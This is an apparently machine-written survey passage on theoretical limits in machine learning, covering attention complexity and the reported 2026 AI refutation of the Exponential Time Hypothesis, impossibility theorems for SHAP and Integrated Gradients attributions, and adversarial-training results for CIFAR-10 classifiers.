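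Engineers now train networks with billions of weights using gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns using exactly three units to perfectly fit any set of examples, including sets built to encode a hard puzzle.

The restriction to three units matters most. For inputs that are strings of zeros and ones, a single unit can switch on for one string and no other. A network with one hidden layer and one hidden unit per positive example can therefore fit any consistent set of examples, and a program can write down the network's weights directly. Such a network is only a lookup table, but it shows why a large network can be easier to fit than a small one. This also makes it less surprising that large networks can fit photographs with randomized labels.

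Gradient descent fails on some data. One example uses 100 switches and a secret subset of about 50, and labels each setting by whether an odd number of the secret switches are on. Slightly more than 100 random examples almost always determine the subset, and a computer can find it quickly by solving linear equations. Gradient descent makes almost no progress, because any wrong guess at the subset, even one that is off by a single switch, predicts the label no better than chance. Some networks compute the right answer, but no series of gradual improvements leads to them. Photographs and ordinary text evidently contain enough partial clues for gradient descent to work.

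### Robust classifiers that exist but are hard to find

Some of the theorems on adversarial examples in an earlier section show that a robust classifier does not exist, and others show that finding one takes more data or more parameters. Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn proposed another explanation in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (2019). They constructed a classification task in which a robust classifier exists and a moderate number of examples is enough to identify it. A simple linear classifier quickly reaches high standard accuracy on this task, but no efficient algorithm of a very common type can find a robust classifier.

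In their task, a fragile feature reveals the label, but an adversary can easily reverse it. A robust pattern also separates the classes, but it lies along a secret direction in a high-dimensional space, and the classes look alike in other directions. The proof covers statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages. These include standard forms of gradient descent but not the equation-solving method for the secret switches. Because the proof is limited to these algorithms, it needs no unproved assumption, but it leaves open whether another kind of algorithm would succeed.

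Nobody has shown that image datasets hide robust patterns in this way. Schmidt and colleagues' network easily fitted its training images under attack, but this does not settle the question, because a large network can fit them by memorizing them. Yang and colleagues' gains from adding dropout show that the usual search for a robust classifier was imperfect, but not that the search is hard in the theorem's sense.

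### The cost of attention

Most language models process text with an operation called attention. Each word fragment, or token, has three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. The model multiplies each token's query with every key, turns the results into weights by taking exponentials, and uses those weights to average the values. With n tokens this takes about n² query-key products, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work.

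*On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) and *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) prove that, under certain conditions, computing self-attention requires time roughly quadratic in the sequence length. Both proofs assume the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), a conjecture about how hard certain logic puzzles are to solve.

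A simple version of the argument starts from the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two lists of n strings of zeros and ones, the task is to find out whether some string in the first list and some string in the second have no 1s in the same position. The obvious method compares all n² pairs.

A program that computes attention can do this job. The strings in the first list become queries and those in the second become keys, scaled so that a pair with s shared ones gets the weight exp(−14s). These keys all have value 0, and an added blank key has weight 1 and value 1. If a query has no match among 1,000 keys, their weights add up to less than 0.001, so the weighted average of the values is above 0.999. If it has a match, the two strings share no ones, so the match also has weight 1 and the average is at most 0.5. A much faster way to compute attention, even approximately, would therefore also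 solve orthogonal vectors much faster.

The argument needs attention weights of very different sizes, which require large numbers in the queries and keys. Alman and Song showed that, under their conditions, attention takes nearly linear time if these numbers stay well below √log n, and about quadratic time in the worst case once they can reach a constant multiple of √log n.

Engineers did have to deal with the quadratic growth in computation. FlashAttention (Dao et al., 2022) still makes all the comparisons but runs faster because it moves less data in and out of memory. Other designers let each token attend only to nearby ones, or replaced attention with a fixed-size summary that the model updates as it reads. Such a summary faces an information limit instead, since it cannot preserve an arbitrary text that contains more bits than it does. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi et al., 2024) proved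 a result of this kind and found that models with attention were better at copying long strings.

Engineers would have noticed the quadratic running time without any theorem, but the theorem gave them a reason to stop looking for an algorithm that computes the same operation much faster on every input.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

SETH concerns satisfiability problems such as 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem has n two-position switches and a list of rules, each of which names three switches and a position for each. A setting of the switches satisfies a rule if at least one of the three is in its named position, and the problem is to decide whether any setting satisfies all the rules. k-SAT allows k switches per rule. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, the best earlier method for 3-SAT took about 1.307ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.39n).

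In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Under the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), the possible saving over brute force also vanishes as the clauses get longer. For every ε above zero, there is some maximum clause length k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

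On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI model had refuted ETH, and Anthropic released its own refutation. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, after producing 14 million tokens with no human input. Both companies checked their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. Lean does not check whether the formal statement expresses the intended result, so Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined OpenAI's statement and found that it does, with a slightly weaker bound.

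The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained the result two days after the announcement. According to Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT for every fixed k, and even counts the solutions, in a time of

2^(C × n × log log n / √log n),

where C is a constant, apart from a factor that grows only polynomially. Dividing the exponent by n leaves C × log log n/√log n, which eventually falls below any fixed c. That refutes ETH. SETH falls too, because the algorithm works for every k.

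The ratio declines extremely slowly. If C were 1 and the logarithms had base 2, it would be 0.75 for 2⁶⁴ variables, 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶ and 0.31 for 2¹⁰²⁴. The earlier record corresponds to a ratio of 0.39. Even with C = 1, the new method would improve on that only beyond 2⁵⁰⁰ variables, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, which is about 10⁸⁰, or 2²⁶⁶.

The actual thresholds are far higher. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper that the main algorithm tries every setting if there are fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. A version in an appendix does the same on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own analysis, the company's algorithm needs more than 10^10000 variables to beat brute force.

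No practical solver becomes faster as a result. On any input that fits in a computer's memory, OpenAI's algorithm is brute force, and existing solvers already do much better on many real problems. Fortnow observed in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a year before the refutation, that good tools can often solve or approximate practical cases of satisfiability and other NP-complete problems. These tools exploit structure that the worst cases lack.

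In *Galactus the Devourer*, Recht (2026) used the episode to criticize complexity theory for judging algorithms by how their running time grows as inputs get larger, which encourages "galactic" algorithms that nobody could run. The criticism also applies to lower bounds. Even if SETH had been true, it would not have set a definite minimum amount of computation for a text of 100,000 tokens, because the bounds that follow from it contain unspecified constants.

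### Which consequences survived

The conditional theorems are all still correct after the refutation, but "if SETH is true, attention takes about quadratic time" is no longer a reason to believe that attention takes quadratic time. As Fortnow points out, the failure of ETH and SETH does not make their consequences false.

SETH limits how fast orthogonal vectors can be solved, because a satisfiability puzzle can be converted into an orthogonal vectors problem. The conversion splits the puzzle's n switches into two halves, each with 2^(n/2) possible settings. Each half-setting becomes a string with one position per rule, which is 0 if the half-setting satisfies the rule and 1 if it does not. Two half-settings, one from each half, solve the puzzle exactly when no rule has a 1 in both strings. A method that solves orthogonal vectors on lists of N strings in N^(2−ε) steps would therefore solve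 the puzzle in about 2^((1−ε/2)n) steps, which SETH rules out.

This construction turns a fast method for orthogonal vectors into a fast method for satisfiability, but it does not work in reverse. The conjecture that orthogonal vectors takes about quadratic time could therefore still be true even if SETH is false, and the argument about attention can be based on that conjecture instead of SETH.

It also still has some indirect support. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) note in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that a similar hypothesis about puzzles with rules of unlimited length is still open. Since the construction works for rules of any length, that hypothesis would imply a version of the orthogonal vectors conjecture that allows somewhat longer strings.

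Other consequences of ETH are now known to be false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists problems for which the new results give subexponential algorithms, including Independent Set, the problem of finding a large group of points in a network with no two connected. But Fortnow notes that the results don't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

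Brunner and colleagues derive slightly weaker forms of many of the remaining lower bounds from a hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. Under this hypothesis, satisfiability on inputs of length n cannot be solved in 2^(n^c) steps for any c below 1. The new algorithm does not contradict it, because the exponent n × log log n/√log n eventually exceeds every such n^c. For finding a round trip through all n points of a flat network, ETH excluded running times of 2^o(√n), while the 1990 hypothesis excludes only 2^(n^(0.5−ε)) for every positive ε. The older hypothesis cannot replace SETH in the argument about attention, however, because it does not distinguish 2ⁿ steps from 2^(n/2).

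Conjectures like the one about orthogonal vectors have a mixed recent record. Gasarch (2026), in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, reports that Anthropic also refuted two popular ones. The 3SUM conjecture was that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes about n² steps, and the new algorithm takes n^1.9992. The other conjecture was about shortest paths between all pairs of points, where the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995. If someone lowered the exponent for attention from 2 to 1.9992, the conjecture about it would also be false, but a text of a million tokens would need only about 1 percent less work, even with no hidden constants. Other beliefs about hardness turned out to be right. Gasarch notes that the Unique Games Conjecture, about the difficulty of approximation, now has a proof. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, recounts that VP ≠ VNP, an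 algebraic counterpart of the belief that NP-hard problems have no fast methods, has also been proved.

### Whether only information limits bind

These cases suggest that information limits, unlike computational ones, constrain real systems. Blum and Rivest's theorem did not stop anyone from training networks, and SETH was false.

Public-key cryptography is the main counterexample. In 1977 Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA, an encryption system that anyone who can factor large numbers can break. Volunteers factored the inventors' 129-digit challenge number in 1994, and in 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number using about 2,700 years of processor time. Better algorithms have brought larger numbers within reach, but users of RSA have stayed ahead by moving to longer ones, such as the 617-digit numbers now in common use.

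The limit held because two common ways around hardness results don't work against RSA. NP-hardness guarantees only that some inputs are hard, but RSA users generate random numbers that seem almost always hard to factor. An approximate answer is also useless to an attacker, who needs the exact factors. Only a better algorithm would help. Nobody has proved that none exists, so confidence in RSA rests largely on experts' failure to find one.

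The other half of the rule is also too simple, because an information limit holds only for the information that the theorem specifies. A bank can ask applicants for more documents, and an observer can watch the same person in a different environment. The limit matters little if the missing information is easy to get. It constrains a system when the information does not exist yet, as with a defendant's future conduct, or when collecting it would be illegal, intrusive or too expensive. A computational limit constrains a system when hard inputs occur in practice, which is most likely when somebody has a reason to choose them.

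## Feature attribution: the theorem and the tests made with it

An applicant rejected by a bank's model may want to know what counted against them and what to change. Feature attribution methods give each feature a number for its contribution to the model's output. These few numbers summarize a function that may have millions of parameters, so they leave out most of what the model does. Several theorems show that they can leave out what the applicant would need to change.

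### What SHAP and Integrated Gradients compute

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among partners. Suppose a bank's applicants score 50 on average and one applicant scores 70. The bank wants to divide the 20 extra points between income and savings. If it fills in only this applicant's income and averages over other people's savings, the score is 60. If it fills in only the savings and averages over other people's incomes, the score is 56. Income therefore adds 10 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, and its SHAP value is the average, 12. Savings add 6 or 10, for a SHAP value of 8.

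With d features, SHAP averages over every order in which the bank could fill them in:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over all sets S of features that exclude j. The term v(S) is the average output when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The first factor is the share of feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks and other models with well-defined slopes, starts from a baseline input x⁰, such as an all-black image. It moves in a straight line to the actual input x and averages the model's slope for each feature along the way:

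IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x⁰ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰)) dα.

People recommend both methods because they satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline, or its average output if the baseline is a whole population. In the bank's case, the attributions of 12 and 8 add up to the difference of 20. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

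### One attribution, opposite slopes

Suppose two models, f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x², each have a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both models. But at the input, f has a slope of 1 and g has a slope of −1. A user who wants a slightly higher output should raise the feature in the first model and lower it in the second, but cannot tell from the attribution which model they have. A third function, x − x², also has a slope of −1 at the input, but its attribution is 0, so an attribution of zero does not show that a model ignores the feature.

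Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that every complete and linear method has this problem if the model could be any of a rich enough class of functions. When a model is a sum of separate functions fⱼ, the two properties together force the attribution of feature j to be

fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)],

where E is the average over the baseline. This depends on the function only at the input and at the baseline. Someone can therefore choose any behaviour near the input and then bend the function further away until the attribution takes any value they like. The construction needs only a function that is piecewise linear away from the input, which ordinary neural networks can represent, and a baseline that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question.

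The theorem treats the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The user applies some rule to the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near the input, such as rising and falling. The rule's success rate for each behaviour is its probability of a correct verdict on the least favourable model with that behaviour. Under the theorem, the two rates add up to at most 1, which the user could achieve without the attribution by tossing a coin (½ and ½) or always answering "rising" (1 and 0). The proof uses a rising model and a falling model with the same attribution. If the rule answers "rising" with probability q for that attribution, it is right with probability q about the rising model and 1 − q about the falling one.

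The result covers two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, which means finding a change to the input that would improve the decision. The other is detecting spurious features, which means checking whether a model relies on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

This is a worst-case claim, and training might never produce the models that mislead the user. But attributions can mislead even about typical members of a very simple class. Consider models of the form ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, an input of 1, and a baseline that is equally often 0.8 and −0.8. The attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope at the input is 2a − 1. They have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31 percent of the time. For polynomials of this kind, Bilodeau and colleagues derived that the signs are opposite 25 to 50 percent of the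 time when the baseline averages zero.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether real training avoids the problem, using five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures). They trained ten networks on each dataset and sampled 20 test examples. For each feature examined, they made 20 copies of the example with that feature shifted up or down by at most a tenth of its range, and ran the network on every copy. This showed whether raising the feature increased the output on average and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They then checked how well the attributions predicted these facts at 40 cut-offs.

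SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On some tabular datasets, three methods based only on the model's behaviour near the input did much better: the gradient, which is the model's slope at the input; SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over nearby points; and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to nearby outputs. The networks' local behaviour was therefore simple enough to infer in those cases, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients did not reveal it.

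The image results are weaker evidence. Every method, including the gradient, performed close to chance on images, so completeness and linearity cannot fully explain the failures. These tests also concerned single pixels, which few users would ask about, and the networks were small. The theorem still covers larger networks, because they can represent more functions, but it does not predict how often attributions mislead about a typical network.

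### Querying the model directly

Someone who can run the model can test its behaviour directly instead of inferring it from an attribution. The bank can change the applicant's income in the file and see what happens to the score. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a guarantee for this approach. Suppose a model's output changes by at most one unit per unit of change in a feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of 0.01 within a range of 0.05. Because the output cannot change abruptly, an effect of that size must extend over part of the range. By their formula, a random query finds it with probability 0.4, so five queries find it 92 percent of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features that vary together, the probability per query falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500, and the user needs roughly 20,000 queries to find the effect 90 percent of the time.

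The number of network runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features examined together, but it is tiny for one feature. In their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues needed only 20 runs per feature to get the correct answers they judged the attributions against. By contrast, to estimate the SHAP values for the tabular data, they averaged over 500 combinations of features and 100 training examples. SHAP can fail even when the output is known not to change abruptly, because the functions on which it fails can also meet that condition.

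The theorem therefore limits the information in the attribution, but anyone with access to the model can easily get the missing information. A bank's engineers have that access, while a refused applicant who receives only a list of reasons usually does not, so the limit constrains applicants far more than engineers.

### Useful advice has to jump

This theorem does not apply to methods that are neither complete nor linear, but another does. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) considers every method that assigns one number to each feature. It proves that for some continuous models, no such method can both provide recourse and be robust. A method provides recourse if its numbers point in a direction that gives the user a sufficient improvement whenever one is within reach. It is robust if its numbers change continuously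 with the input, so that similar people get similar advice.

The function x² shows why. Suppose a user can move x by at most 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. Moving right is enough if x is at least −0.25, and moving left is enough if x is at most 0.25. Below −0.25 only moving left works, so the attribution must be negative, and above 0.25 it must be positive. If the attribution changes continuously, it passes through zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction although both would work.

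Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with a program that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. If they are equally bright, the user can fix the picture by darkening or lightening the background. For one rejected picture, SHAP, LIME, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all produced uniform maps, and following them would not have changed the contrast.

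This theorem does not imply failure at every input. The conflict arises where the best advice switches from one direction to another, although even a quadratic function has such a place. Fokkema and colleagues discuss several ways round it:

- Give up robustness, since recourse is the main purpose, and accept that the advice jumps at some points. Even if these points are rare, many users may be close to one.
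- Use a model simple enough that the nearest acceptable input is always unique. This works for linear models but excludes most others.
- Describe the input with more abstract features in which the model is linear.
- Return a set of options instead of one attribution, such as "make the background darker or lighter".

The last option seems most natural for an applicant, who loses little by hearing two ways to qualify. It works by changing the goal, because the theorem concerns methods that must give a single answer.

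Lenders also face instability between models, not only between applicants. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider correlated features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. Each can partly stand in for the other, so equally good models may differ in which one they mainly rely on. No ranking can then both describe each model faithfully and stay the same across models, unless it allows ties. In their example, retraining a credit model with different random seeds makes income the top factor about half the time. US law requires lenders to send refused applicants a notice, and the main reason it gives could then depend on the seed.

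Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models. This makes reversals rare but leaves interchangeable features tied. A lender that does this pays for the extra training and can no longer always name a single main reason.

### What the attributions do establish

None of these results shows that SHAP or Integrated Gradients calculates anything incorrectly. For both f and g, the feature accounts for the whole rise of 1 from the baseline. SHAP divides a difference from the average among the features, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that only Shapley values do so with four properties: completeness, additivity, equal treatment of features that contribute equally, and zero for features that contribute nothing. If a bank wants to know how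 an applicant's 20 extra points divide between income and savings, SHAP gives a principled answer, but whether the score would go up or down if income rose is a separate question.

For simple models the two questions are closely related. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. Suppose each $1,000 of debt lowers the score by 2 points and the average debt is $10,000. An applicant who owes $15,000 gets an attribution of −10, and dividing by the difference from the average recovers the −2. The sign alone can still mislead, because an applicant who owes $5,000 gets +10 even though more debt would lower that applicant's score too.

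*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how simple a model must be for explanations of its predictions to be informative. The paper defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some of the predictions the model could otherwise make on other inputs. For decision trees, which classify an input through a series of threshold tests, SHAP is informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, meaning the number of tests in a row. Without such a limit, no finite number of SHAP explanations is informative. This is because SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the explained input. A sufficiently deep tree can keep all of these unchanged and still make any predictions on a given sample of other inputs.

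The gradient, which did well in some of the tests on tabular data, is also uninformative in this sense unless the user knows that the slope changes slowly. The standard is strict because an explanation meets it only if it lets the user rule something out with certainty, and one that fails may still be a good clue. Günther and colleagues accept that attributions are useful for exploring data and debugging code. An engineer who sees a large attribution on a watermark can check it by covering the watermark and running the model again, but a refused applicant cannot run such a check.

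### How people read attributions

The defence that attributions answer a different question works only if users know which question that is. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed SHAP values for a credit decision to nine people without training in machine learning. All nine identified the most important features, but four also took the size and sign of a contribution as evidence of what would happen if the feature changed. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and should go up.

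In a second study, with 316 people, participants who received only an attribution and a short note about its meaning answered 49.3 percent of questions correctly. Others first practised with a chatbot that explained what the attribution could not show and supplied a more suitable explanation. When later tested without the chatbot, they scored 76.0 percent. Most of the gain came from questions whose correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". Based on the reported averages, accuracy on those questions was about 37 percent in the first group and 73 percent in the second. Many of these mistakes can therefore be corrected, but showing people the right information was not enough, since interviewees who saw several kinds of explanation side by side often kept their original misreading.

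Experts can make the same inference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a measure of patient survival. The rule may have had no effect, but the values alone do not establish that.

Attributions may still help people predict a model's behavior somewhat better than chance. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a judge given feature values and SHAP values predicted whether a model's output would rise, fall or stay about the same after a change to an important feature. The judge was right 53 percent of the time. Random guessing would score 33 percent, and answering "rise" every time would have scored 47 percent, because the output rose in 28 of the 60 cases.

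Hospital studies have mostly measured whether staff like or use attributions. The heart specialists and other professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* strongly supported SHAP displays, often because the results matched their clinical experience, though one clinician did not know what a SHAP value was. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed SHAP explanations of their schedules, but the researchers did not test whether the nurses interpreted them correctly.

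*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) measured people's decisions as well as their opinions. Its 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases involving credit, fraud, income and maternal health, with or without one of eight versions of SHAP. No version reliably improved accuracy, though the estimates were too imprecise to exclude a modest benefit. But three versions significantly raised confidence, increasing the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50 to 60 percent. The study does not test the theorem directly, because participants judged the cases rather than predicting the model's behaviour.

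## What adversarial training has achieved since 2018

The theorems on adversarial examples make different predictions about what larger networks and more data can do. Since 2018, researchers have published well over a hundred robust classifiers, most of them for CIFAR-10 photographs. The classifiers' results are the longest record for checking these predictions.

### How adversarial training works

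Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst permitted version of each image. If f is the network, θ its weights, x an image, y its label and δ a change to the image, the task is to find

min_θ E[max_δ loss(f_θ(x + δ), y)],

where E is the average over the training images and δ may not change any colour value by more than a fixed bound. The inner maximization looks for the change that most confuses the current network, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to resist it. Programs only approximate the inner maximum, usually in ten small steps per image. This makes each training step about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

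The network learns to resist only the changes that the inner search finds. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives an example in which the search took a single step and the bound was 12/255 of the colour range. The network kept a standard accuracy of 80 percent, but its robust accuracy under a stronger test was zero.

### How RobustBench tests a defence

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. Its main CIFAR-10 ranking tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defence, and lets the adversary change each colour value by at most 8/255. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that nearly all models without robust training fall below 10 percent accuracy on this test. The leaderboard leaves out defences that rely on randomness or extra optimization while classifying an image. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026)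 explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that attacks designed for such defences frequently break them.

Researchers needed a common test because many early defences seemed to work until someone attacked them properly. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 appear on RobustBench with standard accuracies of 89 to 94 percent and robust accuracies between 0 and 1.4 percent. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, scored 75.28 percent under it, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to the method reduced this to 73.10 percent. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, since it measures the share of images on which no attack has succeeded so far.

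The table shows an ordinary network and three adversarially trained ones. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave the method its present form in 2018, and Zhang and colleagues followed with TRADES in 2019. The 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues still ranked first in April 2026.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Madry and colleagues (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
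| Zhang and colleagues (2019) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

A slightly better result from 2025 is missing from the leaderboard. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 95.76 percent standard accuracy and about 75 percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack. An adversary can still fool this network on more than a fifth of the images it otherwise classifies correctly.

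### How much accuracy robustness still costs

Between 2018 and 2024, the best robust accuracy rose by 30 points, and standard accuracy rose too. The early networks therefore had not reached the limit of a fixed trade-off between the two, where a gain in one would have required a loss in the other. This implies that much of the early loss of accuracy came from how researchers trained their networks.

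The ordinary network in the table is a weak baseline, however, because it is smaller than the 2024 leader and was trained on far fewer images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models with several kinds of ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 bound, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, which classifies 99.5 percent of images correctly. The 2024 leader is still almost 6 points behind that classifier.

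A gap of this size is compatible with Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the last few points of accuracy. There is no direct comparison, because Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinarily trained network with the leader's design.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that current methods also give up some standard accuracy without gaining robustness. When they raised the weight that TRADES puts on robustness from 2 to 6, standard accuracy fell from 95.2 to 93.1 percent, and robust accuracy also fell by half a point.

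### Robustness from more data

Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert consider the amount of training data the main factor in robust performance. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, they proved that the data needed for robustness can grow exponentially with the number of features, even when a perfect robust classifier exists. In their construction, an ordinary classifier can read the label from one tiny feature, but an adversary can erase that feature. A robust classifier therefore has to work out the label from the other features, each of which is +1 or −1. An arbitrary lookup table assigns a label to each combination of these features. With 20 of them, the table has about a million entries, so a robust classifier trained on 10,000 examples must guess on 99 percent of new inputs.

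Real photographs are less extreme but share some of this structure. Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 components, ordered by how much the images vary along each. The components after the first 512 contain only about 2 percent of the variation, yet an ordinary network given only these reached about 85 percent accuracy. Ordinary networks can rely on faint patterns that a small change can overwrite, as both this theorem and Tsipras and colleagues' model assume.

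They then trained networks on parts of CIFAR-10, keeping the total computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that provably keep their correct label under any permitted change. Extra computation without extra data helped much less. These networks have built-in limits on how fast their outputs can change, and the permitted changes were smaller than on the main leaderboard, so the 5-point gain does not carry over directly to adversarial training.

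The evidence on adversarial training comes mainly from experiments with synthetic images. Wang and colleagues' best version of a common network design, trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, reached a robust accuracy of about 52 percent. On RobustBench, a network of the same design trained with 20 million additional synthetic images reaches 67 percent, with a standard accuracy of 92 percent. Wu and colleagues changed only the source of the images, replacing the photographs with images drawn from 50 million synthetic ones. Robust accuracy rose from 57 to 74 percent and standard accuracy from 77 to 94 percent.

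These gains fit Schmidt and colleagues' theorem that robustness requires more examples, but they don't show that earlier networks had reached the theorem's limit. Huang and colleagues note that the leading recipe trains its image generator without any additional real photographs. The synthetic images can therefore contain only information from the original photographs and from the assumptions about images built into the generator. Since the theorem's limit applies to every learning method, the improvement suggests that earlier training hadn't used all the information in the photographs.

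Data had a smaller effect in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), which compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Tenfold more data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2 percent on average, and a tenfold larger model reduced it by 13.4 percent. Collecting more images for ordinary training is therefore a slow way to gain robustness. The models also differed in design and training method, so this comparison isolates the effect of data less well than Prach and Lampert's experiment.

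### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how much further data and computation could take adversarial training. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas of the kind

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays. With high-quality images, the best way to spend a larger computing budget was to increase N and D at about the same rate.

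The formulas implied that the previous best network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. They led to a network less than a third of its size that scored almost a point higher with the same amount of computation. To set the record in the table, the team used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number of real training photographs, and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

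The same formulas predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. Reaching human performance, which the team also put at about 90 percent, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024.

That estimate extrapolates the curves to hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the record network, and it assumes one family of networks and one training method. Wu and colleagues beat the record with a different design and a sixth as many synthetic images, so the curves are not a limit on every method. But their gains also took a lot of computation, since training their largest network five times as long added less than 3 points of robust accuracy.

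### Altered images that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues also investigated why the predicted ceiling was below 100 percent. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified, and on average they got about 64 percent right. If people classified all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, human accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46 percent.

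People failed on roughly a tenth of the attacked images because the images no longer matched their original labels. Some showed nothing recognizable, and others seemed to show a different class, such as a horse that now looked like another animal. The team also asked GPT-4 to classify the images. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. The other 727 images, or 7 percent of the test set, were invalid. Without them, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5 percent and the estimated human accuracy 96.5 percent.

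The human figure is rough because it comes from three researchers who knew the purpose of the study. The attacks also targeted the network, so the figure does not measure how people would do against attacks designed to fool them. Still, the finding weakens the assumption, made in much of the theory, that no permitted change alters the correct label. Yang and colleagues had found that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes differ by much more than the permitted change, but an altered photograph of a horse can look like a deer without being close to any photograph of a deer in the dataset.

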